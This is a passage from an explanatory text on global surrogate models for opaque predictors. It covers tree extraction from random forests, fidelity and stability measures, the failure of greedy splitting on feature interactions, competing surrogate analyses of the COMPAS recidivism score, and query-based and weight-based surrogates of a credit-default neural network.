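3. Draw each feature from that cloud's Gaussian, cut off at the ends of its interval.

Every draw now reaches the leaf. The algorithm runs the forest on these inputs and picks the feature and threshold with the largest Gini gain. The Gini impurity of a group is 1 − Σp², where p is the share of each class, so it is 0 when all inputs have the same class and 0.5 when two classes are equally common. To compute the gain, the algorithm multiplies each group's impurity by the share of inputs the group receives, then subtracts the two children's weighted impurities from the parent's. Suppose the forest labels half of all patients high-risk, and a split sends half of the patients to each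 side, with 90% high-risk on the left and 10% on the right. The impurity is 0.5 before the split. Afterwards it is 0.18 on each side, or 0.09 after weighting, so the gain is 0.5 − 0.09 − 0.09 = 0.32. The algorithm splits the leaf with the largest gain and stops early if that gain is zero.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the sample size grows, this procedure converges to what they call the exact greedy tree, the tree it would produce with infinitely many samples at every leaf. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size at which the extracted tree agrees with the exact greedy tree on all but a share ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that every split has a single best choice.

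The theorem does not establish that the exact greedy tree resembles the forest. A tree of fixed size may be unable to represent the forest's function, or the greedy search may choose poor splits. The agreement also applies to inputs drawn from the Gaussian mixture, which may not resemble real patients. Drawing more samples therefore removes the randomness of the extraction but not the errors of the exact greedy tree.

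### Fidelity of the extracted trees

How closely the trees match their models therefore has to be measured. Bastani and colleagues compared their method with CART, a standard tree learner that generates no new inputs, on several forests, networks and control programs. They measured fidelity mostly with the F1 score, which combines the share of the surrogate's positive classifications that match the model with the share of the model's positives that the surrogate finds. Their method scored higher in every comparison, though often only slightly. For a forest that classifies breast tumours, it scored 0.957 against CART's 0.945. The gap was larger for a forest trained on 97 prostate cancer patients, at 0.900 against 0.818, as one would expect if generated inputs help most when real data are scarce.

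On the diabetes forest, Bastani and colleagues' trees had higher fidelity than CART and born-again trees at every size they tried, and a tree with 31 nodes had higher fidelity than a rule list. They also tried decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules, but the learning algorithm could not handle the hundreds of features. On cart-pole, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, their tree beat both rule lists and decision sets by a wide margin. The comparison was not quite even, because the rule learners needed the four continuous measurements cut into bins, which gave them 28 inputs where the tree had 4. Bastani and colleagues think this made the rule learners overfit.

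*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison with a less clear winner. It tested 12 ways of describing a forest on 67 real datasets and 11 simulations. For classification, inTrees, which builds a rule list from the forest's own branches, had the best average fidelity on the real data. Simple trees fitted to the forest's predictions were close behind, and CART did best on the largest datasets, even without generated inputs. For regression, a tree with a separate formula in every leaf matched the forest most closely on 23 of 28 datasets. It needed few splits, but a reader must also interpret the coefficients of each formula.

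High fidelity has since become easy to achieve through queries alone. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the language model GPT-6 Astra imitated clinical models with an average R² of 0.976 after a median of 12 calls to a tool that returned only predictions. But its formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, and about 25 of the 128 were products of two features. Few readers could tell from such a formula what the model does for a given group of patients.

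### A misleading pattern in the diabetes forest

The diabetes tree revealed a problem that had not appeared in an importance ranking. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, one branch tested for a series of minor diagnoses, starting with a fungal infection of the nails. The tree classified patients with any of these diagnoses as low-risk and those with none as high-risk.

A physician confirmed that the diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes and suggested that they indicate a recent visit to a doctor. A doctor who sees an older patient with high cholesterol may recommend changes that lower the risk of diabetes, and people who never see a doctor miss this advice. The data fit this explanation. In this group, patients with no earlier visits had a higher risk of diabetes than patients with one visit, although one would expect those with a visit to be sicker.

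If a hospital used the forest to choose patients for preventive care, it could withdraw that care from people whose risk is low only because they are receiving it. Bastani and colleagues checked that the pattern exists in both the forest and the data, so it is not an artifact of the tree.

None of the diagnoses in this branch was among the forest's 40 most important features by relative influence, a common global score. Abdominal pain, for example, had almost no correlation with high risk across all patients (0.008), but a negative one among those over 50 with high cholesterol (−0.098). The effect applies to one group, so a score for the whole population dilutes it. The tree includes abdominal pain because its first splits had already separated that group.

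The forest was a poor predictor, with an F1 score of 0.24 on the true outcomes. Only 11.8% of the patients had diabetes, and if the share was the same among the test patients, calling everyone high-risk would have scored 0.21. The tree therefore provides evidence about the forest but little about diabetes.

### Learning and reading a rule list

A rule list, as defined in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), always ends with a default rule for inputs that match none of the other rules.

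Learning a rule list usually takes two stages. The first collects candidate rules, typically conditions that hold for many examples. The second chooses some of them and puts them in order. inTrees does the second stage greedily. It picks the candidate with the fewest errors, removes the examples that rule covers, recalculates the other candidates' errors on the remaining examples, and repeats.

Suppose the bank from the loan example has 100 applicants, none of whom earns more than $85,000, and that there are two candidate rules:

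- If debt is above $40,000, refuse. This covers 20 applicants, and the bank's model refuses all of them.
- If income exceeds debt by more than $15,000, lend. This covers 60 applicants, but the model refuses 12 of them, including 10 with debts above $40,000.

The first rule makes no errors, so it goes first and removes the 20 applicants it covers. The second rule then covers only 50 applicants, with 2 errors, so its error rate falls from 20% to 4%. The default rule refuses the remaining 30, as the model does. The list matches the model on 98 of the 100 applicants. In the opposite order, the list would match on only 88, because the lending rule would apply to the 10 heavily indebted applicants first.

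Greedy selection can miss better lists, so other methods search more widely. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015) collects the candidates in advance, then samples many possible ordered lists to find short ones that fit the data well. The 2017 method proves that no list built from its candidates balances accuracy and length better. Both were designed to predict true outcomes, but an analyst can train them on the original model's outputs instead. inTrees takes its candidate rules from the forest but calculates their errors on the true outcomes, so it does not directly optimize fidelity.

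A rule list is a lopsided tree. Each rule is a test whose "yes" branch ends immediately and whose "no" branch leads to the next rule. A full tree can keep splitting on both sides, so it can describe two groups in equal detail. The drawback is repetition, because everything below a split must share that split's condition. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) note in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* that trees may have to grow deep for this reason, while separate rules are more flexible but harder to compare.

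Trees and rule lists also read differently. The path to a leaf in a tree states every condition for reaching it, but a later rule in a list applies only to inputs that failed every earlier rule, so its written condition is incomplete. The bank's second rule, for example, appears to accept anyone whose income exceeds their debt by $15,000, but it applies only to people who owe $40,000 or less.

Bastani and colleagues tested how well people understand the extracted models by asking 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning about the diabetes tree, which had 31 nodes, and a shorter rule list for the same forest. One question asked which patients a hospital should help to quit smoking to reduce diabetes. Students answered significantly more accurately with the tree. When asked which lines of the rule list mattered for patients on arthritis medication, 65% were right, compared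 with 91% for the matching question about the tree. On cart-pole, where the tree was compared with a decision set, the difference was not significant.

These questions tested whether the students understood the surrogate, not the forest. Bastani and colleagues separately checked whether the surrogate's answers held for the forest on the four questions where this was possible. The tree's answers held on all four, and the rule list's on three.

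The advantage of trees does not hold in every study. Yuan and colleagues review one earlier study in which structured if-then-else text beat both trees and tables when readers had to find the conditions for a particular action, and another in which tables worked best. The format should probably depend on the questions readers will ask.

### Trees that change from one extraction to the next

If a second extraction produced a different diabetes tree, a reader might draw different conclusions about the same forest. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the forest, compared every pair, and calculated the share of corresponding nodes with the same feature and threshold.

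| Method | 2,000 samples | 20,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling inside each leaf | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Born-again trees | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Sampling inside each leaf more than doubled the stability, but even with 20,000 samples a third of the nodes differed. The trees in the user study came from only 1,000 samples, so they were probably less stable than any in the table. The measure is strict because a different split near the top of a tree changes most of the nodes below it.

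Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, worked out how many samples a stable tree needs. At every split, their method compares the best candidate with its rivals and estimates the probability that a fresh sample would favour a rival. If that probability is too high, it generates more inputs. For two candidates whose true gains differ by Δ, the required number is roughly

n = 2z²σ²/Δ²

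where σ measures how much the comparison varies from input to input and z depends on the confidence required. Halving the difference between two candidates therefore quadruples the number of samples. The convergence theorem rules out exact ties, but near ties are common and expensive.

In a simulation with five features, Zhou and colleagues extracted a tree 100 times from the same forest. They got the same structure every time only when they allowed up to a million samples per split. Average fidelity, or agreement with the forest, was about 95% and hardly improved as they raised the limit from 10,000 to a million. Someone who checked only fidelity would have stopped at 10,000 samples and reported a structure that depended partly on chance.

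They also shortened an 88-question test for severe depression. The tree they extracted used at most five questions per person and agreed with the original forest about 90% of the time. With up to 500,000 samples per split, 86 of 100 extractions gave the same tree. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) reports more consistent structures than this method produced on two datasets. It suggests that building a tree one split at a time contributes to the inconsistency, since each split depends on the ones before it.

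Different trees can give the same explanation. For x₁·x₂, one tree can test x₁ first and another x₂ first, and both give the right output for every input. A reader who took the top feature to be the most important would draw opposite conclusions from the two trees, even though the order of the tests here depends only on how the search happened to run.

Other pairs of trees differ in what they compute. Two trees that each match a network on 94% of inputs can disagree with each other on up to 12%, and they may also use different features. Mairhöfer and colleagues measured separately whether surrogates used the same features as the forest and whether they made the same predictions, and the surrogates often ranked differently on the two measures. For regression, the most typical tree from inside the forest came closest to the forest's use of features on the real data, but its predictions were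 comparatively far from the forest's. In simulations with linear effects, a linear model matched the forest's predictions well but used a different set of features.

Whether this matters depends on the tree's purpose. Zhou and colleagues argue that a tree that replaces the original model is a valid account of its own decisions, even if chance shaped it. The five-question depression test is one such tree. But if a tree is meant to explain the original model, its structure should be reproducible. The 2015 paper on Bayesian rule lists presents having many equally good lists as an advantage because users can choose the one they prefer, but this is a problem for someone trying to learn what a forest does.

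The tree's reproducibility is also limited, because Zhou and colleagues control only the randomness in the generated inputs. Retraining the forest on new patients could still change the tree, and they leave that question open.

### The greedy search on x₁·x₂

All these tree-growing methods choose one split at a time, which makes interactions between features hard to detect. Suppose a model outputs "positive" when x₁·x₂ is above zero and "negative" otherwise, where x₁ and x₂ are again +1 or −1 at random. Half of all inputs are positive, so the Gini impurity is 0.5. After a split on x₁, half of the inputs on each side are still positive. The weighted impurities of the two sides are 0.25 each and add up to 0.5, so the gain is zero. A split on x₂ also has zero gain.

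The exact greedy tree of Bastani and colleagues stops splitting when the gain is zero, so here it is a single leaf that gives the same answer for every input and agrees with the model half the time. A tree with only three internal nodes would match the model on every input, but the greedy method doesn't find it because the first split has no gain on its own.

TREPAN's tests can combine conditions, which might help:

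| Test | Share of inputs that pass | Positive among those that pass | Positive among the rest | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = +1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₂ = +1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2-of-{x₁ = +1, x₂ = +1} | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.31 bits |
| 1-of-{x₁ = +1, x₂ = +1} | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.31 bits |

Useful tests exist, but TREPAN's search doesn't find them when gains are exact. In the pseudocode in Craven's thesis, the search begins with a trivial test that has zero gain because every input passes it. A single condition replaces this test only if its gain is strictly larger, and neither x₁ nor x₂ meets that requirement. The search then tries to extend the trivial test by one condition, but this produces the same single conditions, again with zero gain, so the search stops. TREPAN therefore fails just as the Gini algorithm does.

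In practice, random variation lets TREPAN find a useful test. TREPAN estimates its gains from a sample, and with 1,000 inputs a worthless condition has an apparent gain of about 0.0007 bits on average. That is enough for a condition such as x₁ = +1 to replace the trivial test. Adding x₂ = +1 then raises the gain to 0.31 bits, and every input that passes the resulting test is positive. For the rest, TREPAN can split on x₁ alone and then on x₂ alone, because its ban on reusing features applies only to m-of-n tests. The finished tree has three internal nodes and matches the model on every input.

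This noise also helps the Gini algorithm. Its estimated gain is slightly above zero, so it splits on x₁ or x₂ by chance, and the next splits complete the tree. The convergence theorem does not apply because the two features are tied.

Irrelevant features make such luck less likely. With eight of them added to x₁ and x₂, all ten features look equally useless, and the Gini algorithm chooses an irrelevant one first about four times in five. It then faces the same problem in each half of the data, with fewer nodes left. TREPAN does no better, because adding x₁ to a test on an irrelevant feature still gives no real gain. Craven writes that TREPAN did not seem to suffer from this short-sightedness in his experiments, perhaps because of its m-of-n tests. The calculation supports that explanation only for cases where one of the two relevant features is already in the test.

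Mairhöfer and colleagues simulated almost this situation, with 20 features of which only two mattered, through an either-or rule. Two methods, inTrees and ART, used both relevant features and no others. ART builds a new tree to resemble the forest's trees, and both methods start from the forest's own splits. A random forest considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split, so some of its trees will test a relevant feature even if it looks no better than the rest. RuleFit, which fits a weighted combination of rules to the forest's predictions, matched those predictions even more closely, but its use of features differed considerably from the forest's.

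The forest's splits can't be reused when only its outputs are available, and a neural network has no splits. The other remedy is to compare whole trees instead of single splits. Vidal and Ferry point out that solvers for optimal trees and rule lists can also produce surrogates. Such a search would find the tree for x₁·x₂ immediately because it evaluates both levels together. The computation required grows quickly with the number of features that interact. The 384 features in the diabetes data form 73,536 pairs and about 9.4 million triples, even before counting possible thresholds.

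## The COMPAS risk score: three attempts to explain it with a simpler model

TREPAN and the diabetes tree relied on running the original model on thousands of new inputs, which outsiders often cannot do with a commercial model. A well-known example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which courts and jails in the United States use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Three groups fitted simpler models to COMPAS scores from the same Florida county and reached different conclusions about race.

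### What COMPAS computes

Northpointe, now called equivant, sells COMPAS and keeps its calculations secret. The news organisation ProPublica reports that the company derives its scores from 137 questions, some answered by defendants and others from criminal records. But most of the questions do not affect the risk scores. In 2018, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* stated that the risk model has only six inputs and that the other questions mostly assess needs. An input can be a subscale that combines several questions.

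Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the formula for the risk of violent crime as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest, and three subscales. Both ages have negative weights, so older people get lower scores. Race is not in the formula. The guide does not give the weights or explain how the answers combine into subscales.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, list the subscales for this score and for the general one, which covers any crime. They also count how many of the questions they could answer from public data:

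| Subscale | Score it feeds | Questions | Answerable from public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General | 4 | 4 |
| Substance abuse | General | 10 | 0 |
| Vocation and education | Both | 12 | 0 |
| History of violence | Violent | 9 | 8 |
| History of noncompliance | Violent | 5 | 3 |

Outsiders lack 22 of the 26 questions behind the general score. COMPAS computes a raw score, which can take any value, and then converts it to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

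### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. They could not submit invented defendants to COMPAS and see how the score changed, so they had to work with a fixed table of scores and records.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants awaiting trial. The regression is a global surrogate for COMPAS because it predicts whether COMPAS gave a defendant a medium or high score rather than a low one. Each feature adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a medium or high score. Being under 25 adds 1.308, being over 45 subtracts 1.356, and each prior offence adds 0.269. Being black adds 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069.

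ProPublica summarised the last figure by saying that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. That holds for the regression's reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no new offence within two years. His predicted chance of a medium or high score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is black, which is 45% higher. For men under 25 with three prior offences, the chances are 64% for white men and 74% for black men, so the relative gap is only 16%.

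The regression also controlled for whether the defendant reoffended in the next two years, which COMPAS could not have known. Including that control makes sense for testing whether people who later behave alike receive different scores, but it is odd in a description of how COMPAS computes the scores.

ProPublica did not need a surrogate for its best-known finding. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, dispute ProPublica's statistics and conclude that it failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. A separate problem with the regression is how it handles age.

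### How an effect of age can look like an effect of race

Suppose a risk score depends only on age. It is 8 at age 20, 4 at age 30 and 2 at age 40. Group A has four people aged 20 and one aged 30, while group B has four people aged 30 and one aged 40. An analyst fits a surrogate with a straight line for age and a separate term for group A. The best fit is

score ≈ 13.2 − 0.3 × age + 0.6 (if in group A)

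| Group and age | People | Score | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 20 | 4 | 8 | 7.8 |
| A, 30 | 1 | 4 | 4.8 |
| B, 30 | 4 | 4 | 4.2 |
| B, 40 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

The surrogate adds 0.6 points for members of group A, although the score does not depend on group. The true curve is steeper at younger ages. A single straight line through all ten people is therefore too low at 20, where most of group A are, and too high at 30, where most of group B are. The group term corrects part of this error.

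The surrogate has an R² of 0.97 and would have 0.96 without the group term, so fidelity does not reveal the mistake. The analyst could discover it by giving each age its own level, which would raise the R² to 1 and reduce the group term to zero.

The size and sign of the false effect depend on the age distribution. With some other distributions, the effect is zero or makes the younger group look favoured. So if a surrogate handles age wrongly, its race coefficient is unreliable, but the true effect of race is not necessarily smaller.

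ProPublica's regression grouped age into three bands instead of fitting a straight line. This can cause the same error within each band, because the regression treats everyone in a band alike, such as people aged 26 and 44.

### Distill-and-Compare: one model for the scores and another for the outcomes

A more flexible surrogate can avoid this fault. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, used additive models, which have the form

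output = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

Each feature has its own curve, which can bend to fit the data, and the output is the sum of the curves. A reader can plot each curve and see how the output changes with that feature. A purely additive model cannot represent interactions such as x₁·x₂, so Tan and colleagues' version can also include terms for pairs of features.

They fitted two such models to the same people and features. The first, the mimic model, predicts the risk score and is a global surrogate. The second predicts the actual outcome, such as whether the person reoffended. Since both models are sums of curves, an analyst can subtract a feature's curve in one from its curve in the other to see where the score assigns more or less risk than the outcomes justify. It is much less obvious how to subtract one decision tree from another.

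The subtraction requires a common scale. For example, the Chicago Police Department's score for the risk of being involved in a shooting is barely related to the real risk below 350 points, but above that the two rise sharply together. Before subtracting, Tan and colleagues rescaled such scores so that equal steps in the score matched equal steps in the log-odds of the outcome, but they did not need to do this for COMPAS.

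They tested the method on two scores whose inputs were known:

- Other researchers had proposed a simple score for whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It adds 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues computed it for 126,457 stops with 40 features each. The mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature 0.
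- The Chicago data contain 16 features, of which the police say their score uses 8. The mimic model gave importance to those 8 and none to the others, which include race and sex. The outcome model did give importance to the unused features, so the mimic model had not simply picked up whatever predicts shootings.

These results show that the method can separate used from unused features when the table contains all the used ones. A harder test, closer to the situation with COMPAS, would remove some of Chicago's 8 used features and check whether the mimic model still ignores race.

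For COMPAS, the two models agreed closely on prior offences and on ages 20 to 70. They disagreed on race, where the mimic model assigned black defendants more risk, and white defendants less, than the outcomes justified. Tan and colleagues add that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination. The mimic model also assigned women too much risk. ProPublica's figures, which don't rely on a surrogate, support this. Among defendants COMPAS rated high-risk, 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men.

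Tan and colleagues argue that agreement on prior offences makes the mimic model more credible. That agreement is weak evidence, because both models lack the same features and can be distorted in the same way. The outcome curves also depend on the accuracy of ProPublica's records. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the files ProPublica built to study two-year reoffending. An error in the outcomes would affect the outcome model but not the mimic model, which is trained only on the scores.

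### Testing for missing features

Tan and colleagues also devised a test for features that the original model uses but the analyst's data lack. Suppose COMPAS uses employment, employment helps to predict reoffending, and the data do not include it. The mimic model and the outcome model will then both make errors on people whose employment is unusual for their age and record, so their errors should be positively correlated.

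For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores they examined, including one from the lender Lending Club, no interval extended above 0.03. They concluded that the ProPublica data probably lack key features that COMPAS uses, which is consistent with the 22 missing questions. The test cannot detect a missing feature that COMPAS uses if that feature does not help predict reoffending.

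The surrogates' low fidelity supports the same conclusion. On the scale from 1 to 10, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 2.11 for a linear model, 2.01 for the additive model and 2.02 for a random forest. If the scores were spread evenly over the scale, always guessing the middle would give an error of 2.87. Adding 3,000 people to the training set reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on just 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1.

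Low fidelity was a warning in this case, but a surrogate with missing features can also have high fidelity. Suppose a score gives everyone 4 points and adds 2 for anyone without a job. The analyst knows which of two equally large groups each person belongs to, but not whether they have a job.

| Without a job in group A | Without a job in group B | False effect of group A | R² of surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
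| 60% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 5% | 1.8 | 0.81 |

The more closely group membership correlates with employment, the better it can substitute for employment in the simpler model. This increases both the model's fidelity and the false effect it assigns to group membership. A more flexible curve cannot fix this, because the table contains no employment data.

### Reconstructing the age term from the lowest scores

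Rudin and colleagues tried to get around the missing features by looking only at the lowest score at each age. A regression describes the average score at each age, which includes the effects of the missing features. But if those features can only raise the score, the person with the lowest score at a given age may be someone for whom they add nothing, in which case that person's score depends on age alone.

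They plotted raw scores against age and fitted a curve along the lower edge. For the general score, the curve consists of three straight pieces:

| Age | Age term |
|---|---|
| Up to 33.27 | −0.056 × age − 0.181 |
| 33.27 to 49.82 | −0.033 × age − 0.961 |
| 49.82 and over | −0.021 × age − 1.534 |

The term falls by 0.56 between the ages of 20 and 30, but by only 0.21 between 50 and 60. The curve for the violent score is similar but starts even more steeply, falling by 0.205 a year up to about age 22. If COMPAS used age as the practitioners' guide describes, the lower edge would be a single straight line.

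Reading the age term from the edge requires four assumptions:

1. The raw score is a sum of separate terms for age, age at first arrest and each subscale.
2. The subscale terms are never negative.
3. At any given age, the lowest possible score belongs to someone whose first arrest was at that age and whose subscale terms are all zero.
4. For most ages, the data contain such a person.

The fourth assumption is the hardest to check, because the public data do not cover the substance abuse subscale or the vocation and education subscale. In a 2018 preprint of the same article, Rudin, Wang and Coker give indirect evidence for it. At many ages, several people on the edge had the same raw score, which would be unlikely if answers missing from the data had added different amounts to their scores. They also tested whether the curve appears only because the data contain more young people, which makes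 extreme scores at young ages more likely. When they limited each age to 150 people, the curve hardly changed.

The edge may also combine two terms, since everyone on it is assumed to have been first arrested at their current age. Rudin and colleagues looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and did not find one.

Their age term is highest at ages 18 and 19, where Tan and colleagues' mimic model assigned low risk. Tan and colleagues suggest that COMPAS may handle interactions between age and other features poorly. Missing features could also explain the conflict. One of the criminal involvement questions asks how often the person has been sentenced to probation as an adult, and an 18-year-old has had little time to accumulate such sentences. A surrogate without this information would attribute the resulting low scores to age. More generally, Rudin and colleagues think that Tan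 and colleagues probably chose the right form of model but could not get the right curves from ProPublica's features.

### What the age term implies about race

The median age at assessment in Broward County was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. ProPublica's regression put both ages in the same band, but the reconstructed age term is 0.34 points higher at 27 than at 33. Some of the apparent effect of race could therefore be an effect of age.

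Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age term from each raw score and predicted the remainder from criminal history and the two ages, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error for the general score from 0.573 to 0.562 with a linear model, and from 0.521 to 0.506 with boosted trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small trees. The results for the violent score were similar. Because the models without race were almost as accurate, the researchers concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

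However, a small change in error can hide a noticeable gap between groups. If two equally large groups differed by 0.22 points on average after adjusting for the other features, adding group to the linear model would reduce its error by the amount found. A difference of 0.22 points corresponds to about four years of age among defendants under 33. The calculation is rough because the data contain more than two racial groups, but it means these results do not rule out a gap between races, even though they show that ProPublica's coefficient is not good evidence for one.

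If a gap remains, the missing questions about work, education and drug use could cause it even if COMPAS does not use race. For some purposes, it does not matter whether COMPAS uses race directly. Tan and colleagues include race in their mimic models because a score that never receives race can still treat groups differently through correlated features. A race term in a surrogate can fairly summarize who gets higher scores among people with similar recorded features, but it does not show that race is part of the COMPAS formula.

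Rudin and colleagues also concluded that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history, which is surprising for a crime risk score. They weakened this claim in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), a reply to commentators. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe had pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas their original article had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When Rudin and colleagues counted arrests instead, the plot against criminal history showed a somewhat clearer lower edge. The weak dependence may therefore have come partly from how they coded the data.

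### Should courts use models that need explaining?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin draws on cases like this one to argue that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

Her central argument is about how closely an explanation matches the original model. If the match were perfect, nobody would need the original. If the explanation matches on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Even a surrogate that matches almost everywhere may use different features from the original. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

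Rudin says that readable models are usually not much less accurate than complex ones when the features are meaningful quantities such as age and number of arrests. Her example is a list of three rules, which she reports is as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Tan and colleagues' results also suggest that complexity adds little accuracy here. Their linear model and their random forest both ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender 73% of the time.

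Rudin also points to practical problems caused by opacity. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current charge into account, so a judge has to combine the score with the charge without knowing how much weight the score gives to anything else. Data-entry errors are another problem. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after an error on his COMPAS form, and he could not show that the error had changed his score. Rudin calculates that if 1% of entries are wrong, more than half of all questionnaires with over 130 entries will contain an error. This overstates the risk to any one score, because only 26 questions count toward it. At the same error rate, about 23% of defendants would have an error in those answers.

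In 2018, equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, argued that if simple models do as well as COMPAS, that confirms COMPAS predicts well. It also objected that researchers had probably built and tested a rival two-question scale on the same data, which can exaggerate accuracy. The first argument supports the score's accuracy but gives no reason to keep its formula secret.

In their 2020 commentary, which Rudin and colleagues quote in their reply, Jackson and Mendoza wrote that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues answer that defendants do not have this access. In Wisconsin, reports to the sentencing court must state that the company treats the weighting of factors as proprietary. Jackson and Mendoza also wrote that the formula in the guide was an informal description and that transformations of the variables were beyond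 the guide's scope, which suggests that COMPAS may transform age, as the lower edge implies. They raised a fair objection to how Rudin and colleagues tested whether age still mattered after the subtraction. The test compared models with and without current age, but both kept age at first arrest, which could stand in for current age.

Another commentator, Alexandra Chouldechova, argued that bias from unrepresentative training data may be no easier to find in a simple model than in an opaque one. She cited studies of a health-care algorithm and of face-analysis software in which simple statistics on the outputs revealed the unfairness. Rudin and colleagues replied that a readable formula often does make bias easier to find, and also helps with data errors and with combining the score with other information.

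Rudin's argument is strongest for a court or agency that can choose which model to use. An outsider auditing a secret model, as ProPublica did, can only explain it or leave it unexamined. Rudin's own work on COMPAS is also an outsider's explanation, and it uncovered a likely discrepancy between the score and its documentation.

### What remains unknown about COMPAS

Nobody outside Northpointe and its customers can check the reconstructed age term against the real formula, and the fitted curve describes only Broward County. The subscale weights are still secret, as is how answers combine into the subscales, so outsiders cannot tell how much a defendant's job, schooling or drug use affects the score, or whether a racial gap would remain after controlling for all the inputs.

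It is also unclear how often the scores are wrong. Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal records who had the lowest possible violence score. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon. Someone may have entered the wrong data into COMPAS. The public records could also be at fault, since ProPublica checked 400 of its matches between scores and criminal records and found that 3.75% were wrong.

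In their reply, Rudin and colleagues wrote that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent. If the formula were published, anyone could compute each input's effect directly. A surrogate for COMPAS would then be useful only as a shorter summary, and its users could check it against the original on any input.

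## The credit-default network: where a surrogate disagrees with its model

The researchers who studied COMPAS had real defendants' scores but could not run the model on new inputs. Banks and hospitals often keep their records private, so an analyst may instead be able to run a model on any input but have no records of real people. *Explaining neural networks without access to training data* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong in that situation, using a neural network that predicts whether credit card clients will default on a payment.

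The data describe 30,000 clients in Taiwan using 23 features, including their credit limit, their age, and six months of bills, payments and delays. Marton and colleagues treated these data as unavailable, so they ran the network on 10,000 random inputs and fitted a small decision tree to its outputs. The tree first tests whether the client's payment six months earlier exceeded 373,000 New Taiwan dollars. If it did, the tree predicts "no default", whatever the client's payment history.

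Only 6 of the 30,000 clients had paid that much. The tree predicts "default" for all but one of the others. It matched the network on 82.7% of the random inputs but on only 25.3% of real clients.

### Why the tree scored well on random inputs

Marton and colleagues generated each feature separately. They picked a type of distribution at random, such as normal or uniform, drew values from two randomly chosen versions of it, and rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1. Very large payments are rare among real clients but common among these generated inputs, so the tree's first split concerns a group that contains very few real clients.

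A rough calculation shows how one tree can get both scores. Suppose it agrees with the network on every input above the threshold and on 25% of those below. If three-quarters of the random inputs lie above the threshold, fidelity is 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 25%, or about 81%. Only 0.02% of real clients lie above the threshold, so fidelity on their data is about 25%.

The tree may therefore be right about how the network treats huge payments. Marton and colleagues argue that a surrogate should match the network mainly where real inputs are concentrated. That makes sense for describing how a bank treats its clients, but someone checking how the network responds when a clerk types an extra zero would also care about rare inputs.

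More random inputs would not have helped, since going beyond 10,000 brought no considerable improvement in average fidelity across eight datasets. TREPAN avoids this particular mistake by drawing each feature from its distribution in the training data, but this requires access to that data.

The published tree's low fidelity was partly bad luck. Over ten runs, each with newly chosen distributions, the same procedure averaged 69.2% fidelity, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points. An analyst without real client records could not have told a good run from a bad one, but 100 records would have revealed about 75 disagreements between the published tree and the network. The records would not have needed true outcomes, because fidelity only measures whether the tree and the network agree.

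### Predicting a tree from the network's weights

Marton and colleagues' alternative, called an I-Net, runs no queries at all. It is a second neural network that takes the first network's weights as input and outputs a decision tree. Building one takes three steps:

1. Generate thousands of artificial datasets with many different distributions.
2. Train a network on each dataset and save its weights.
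3. Train the I-Net to turn each set of weights into a tree that matches that network on the network's own training data.

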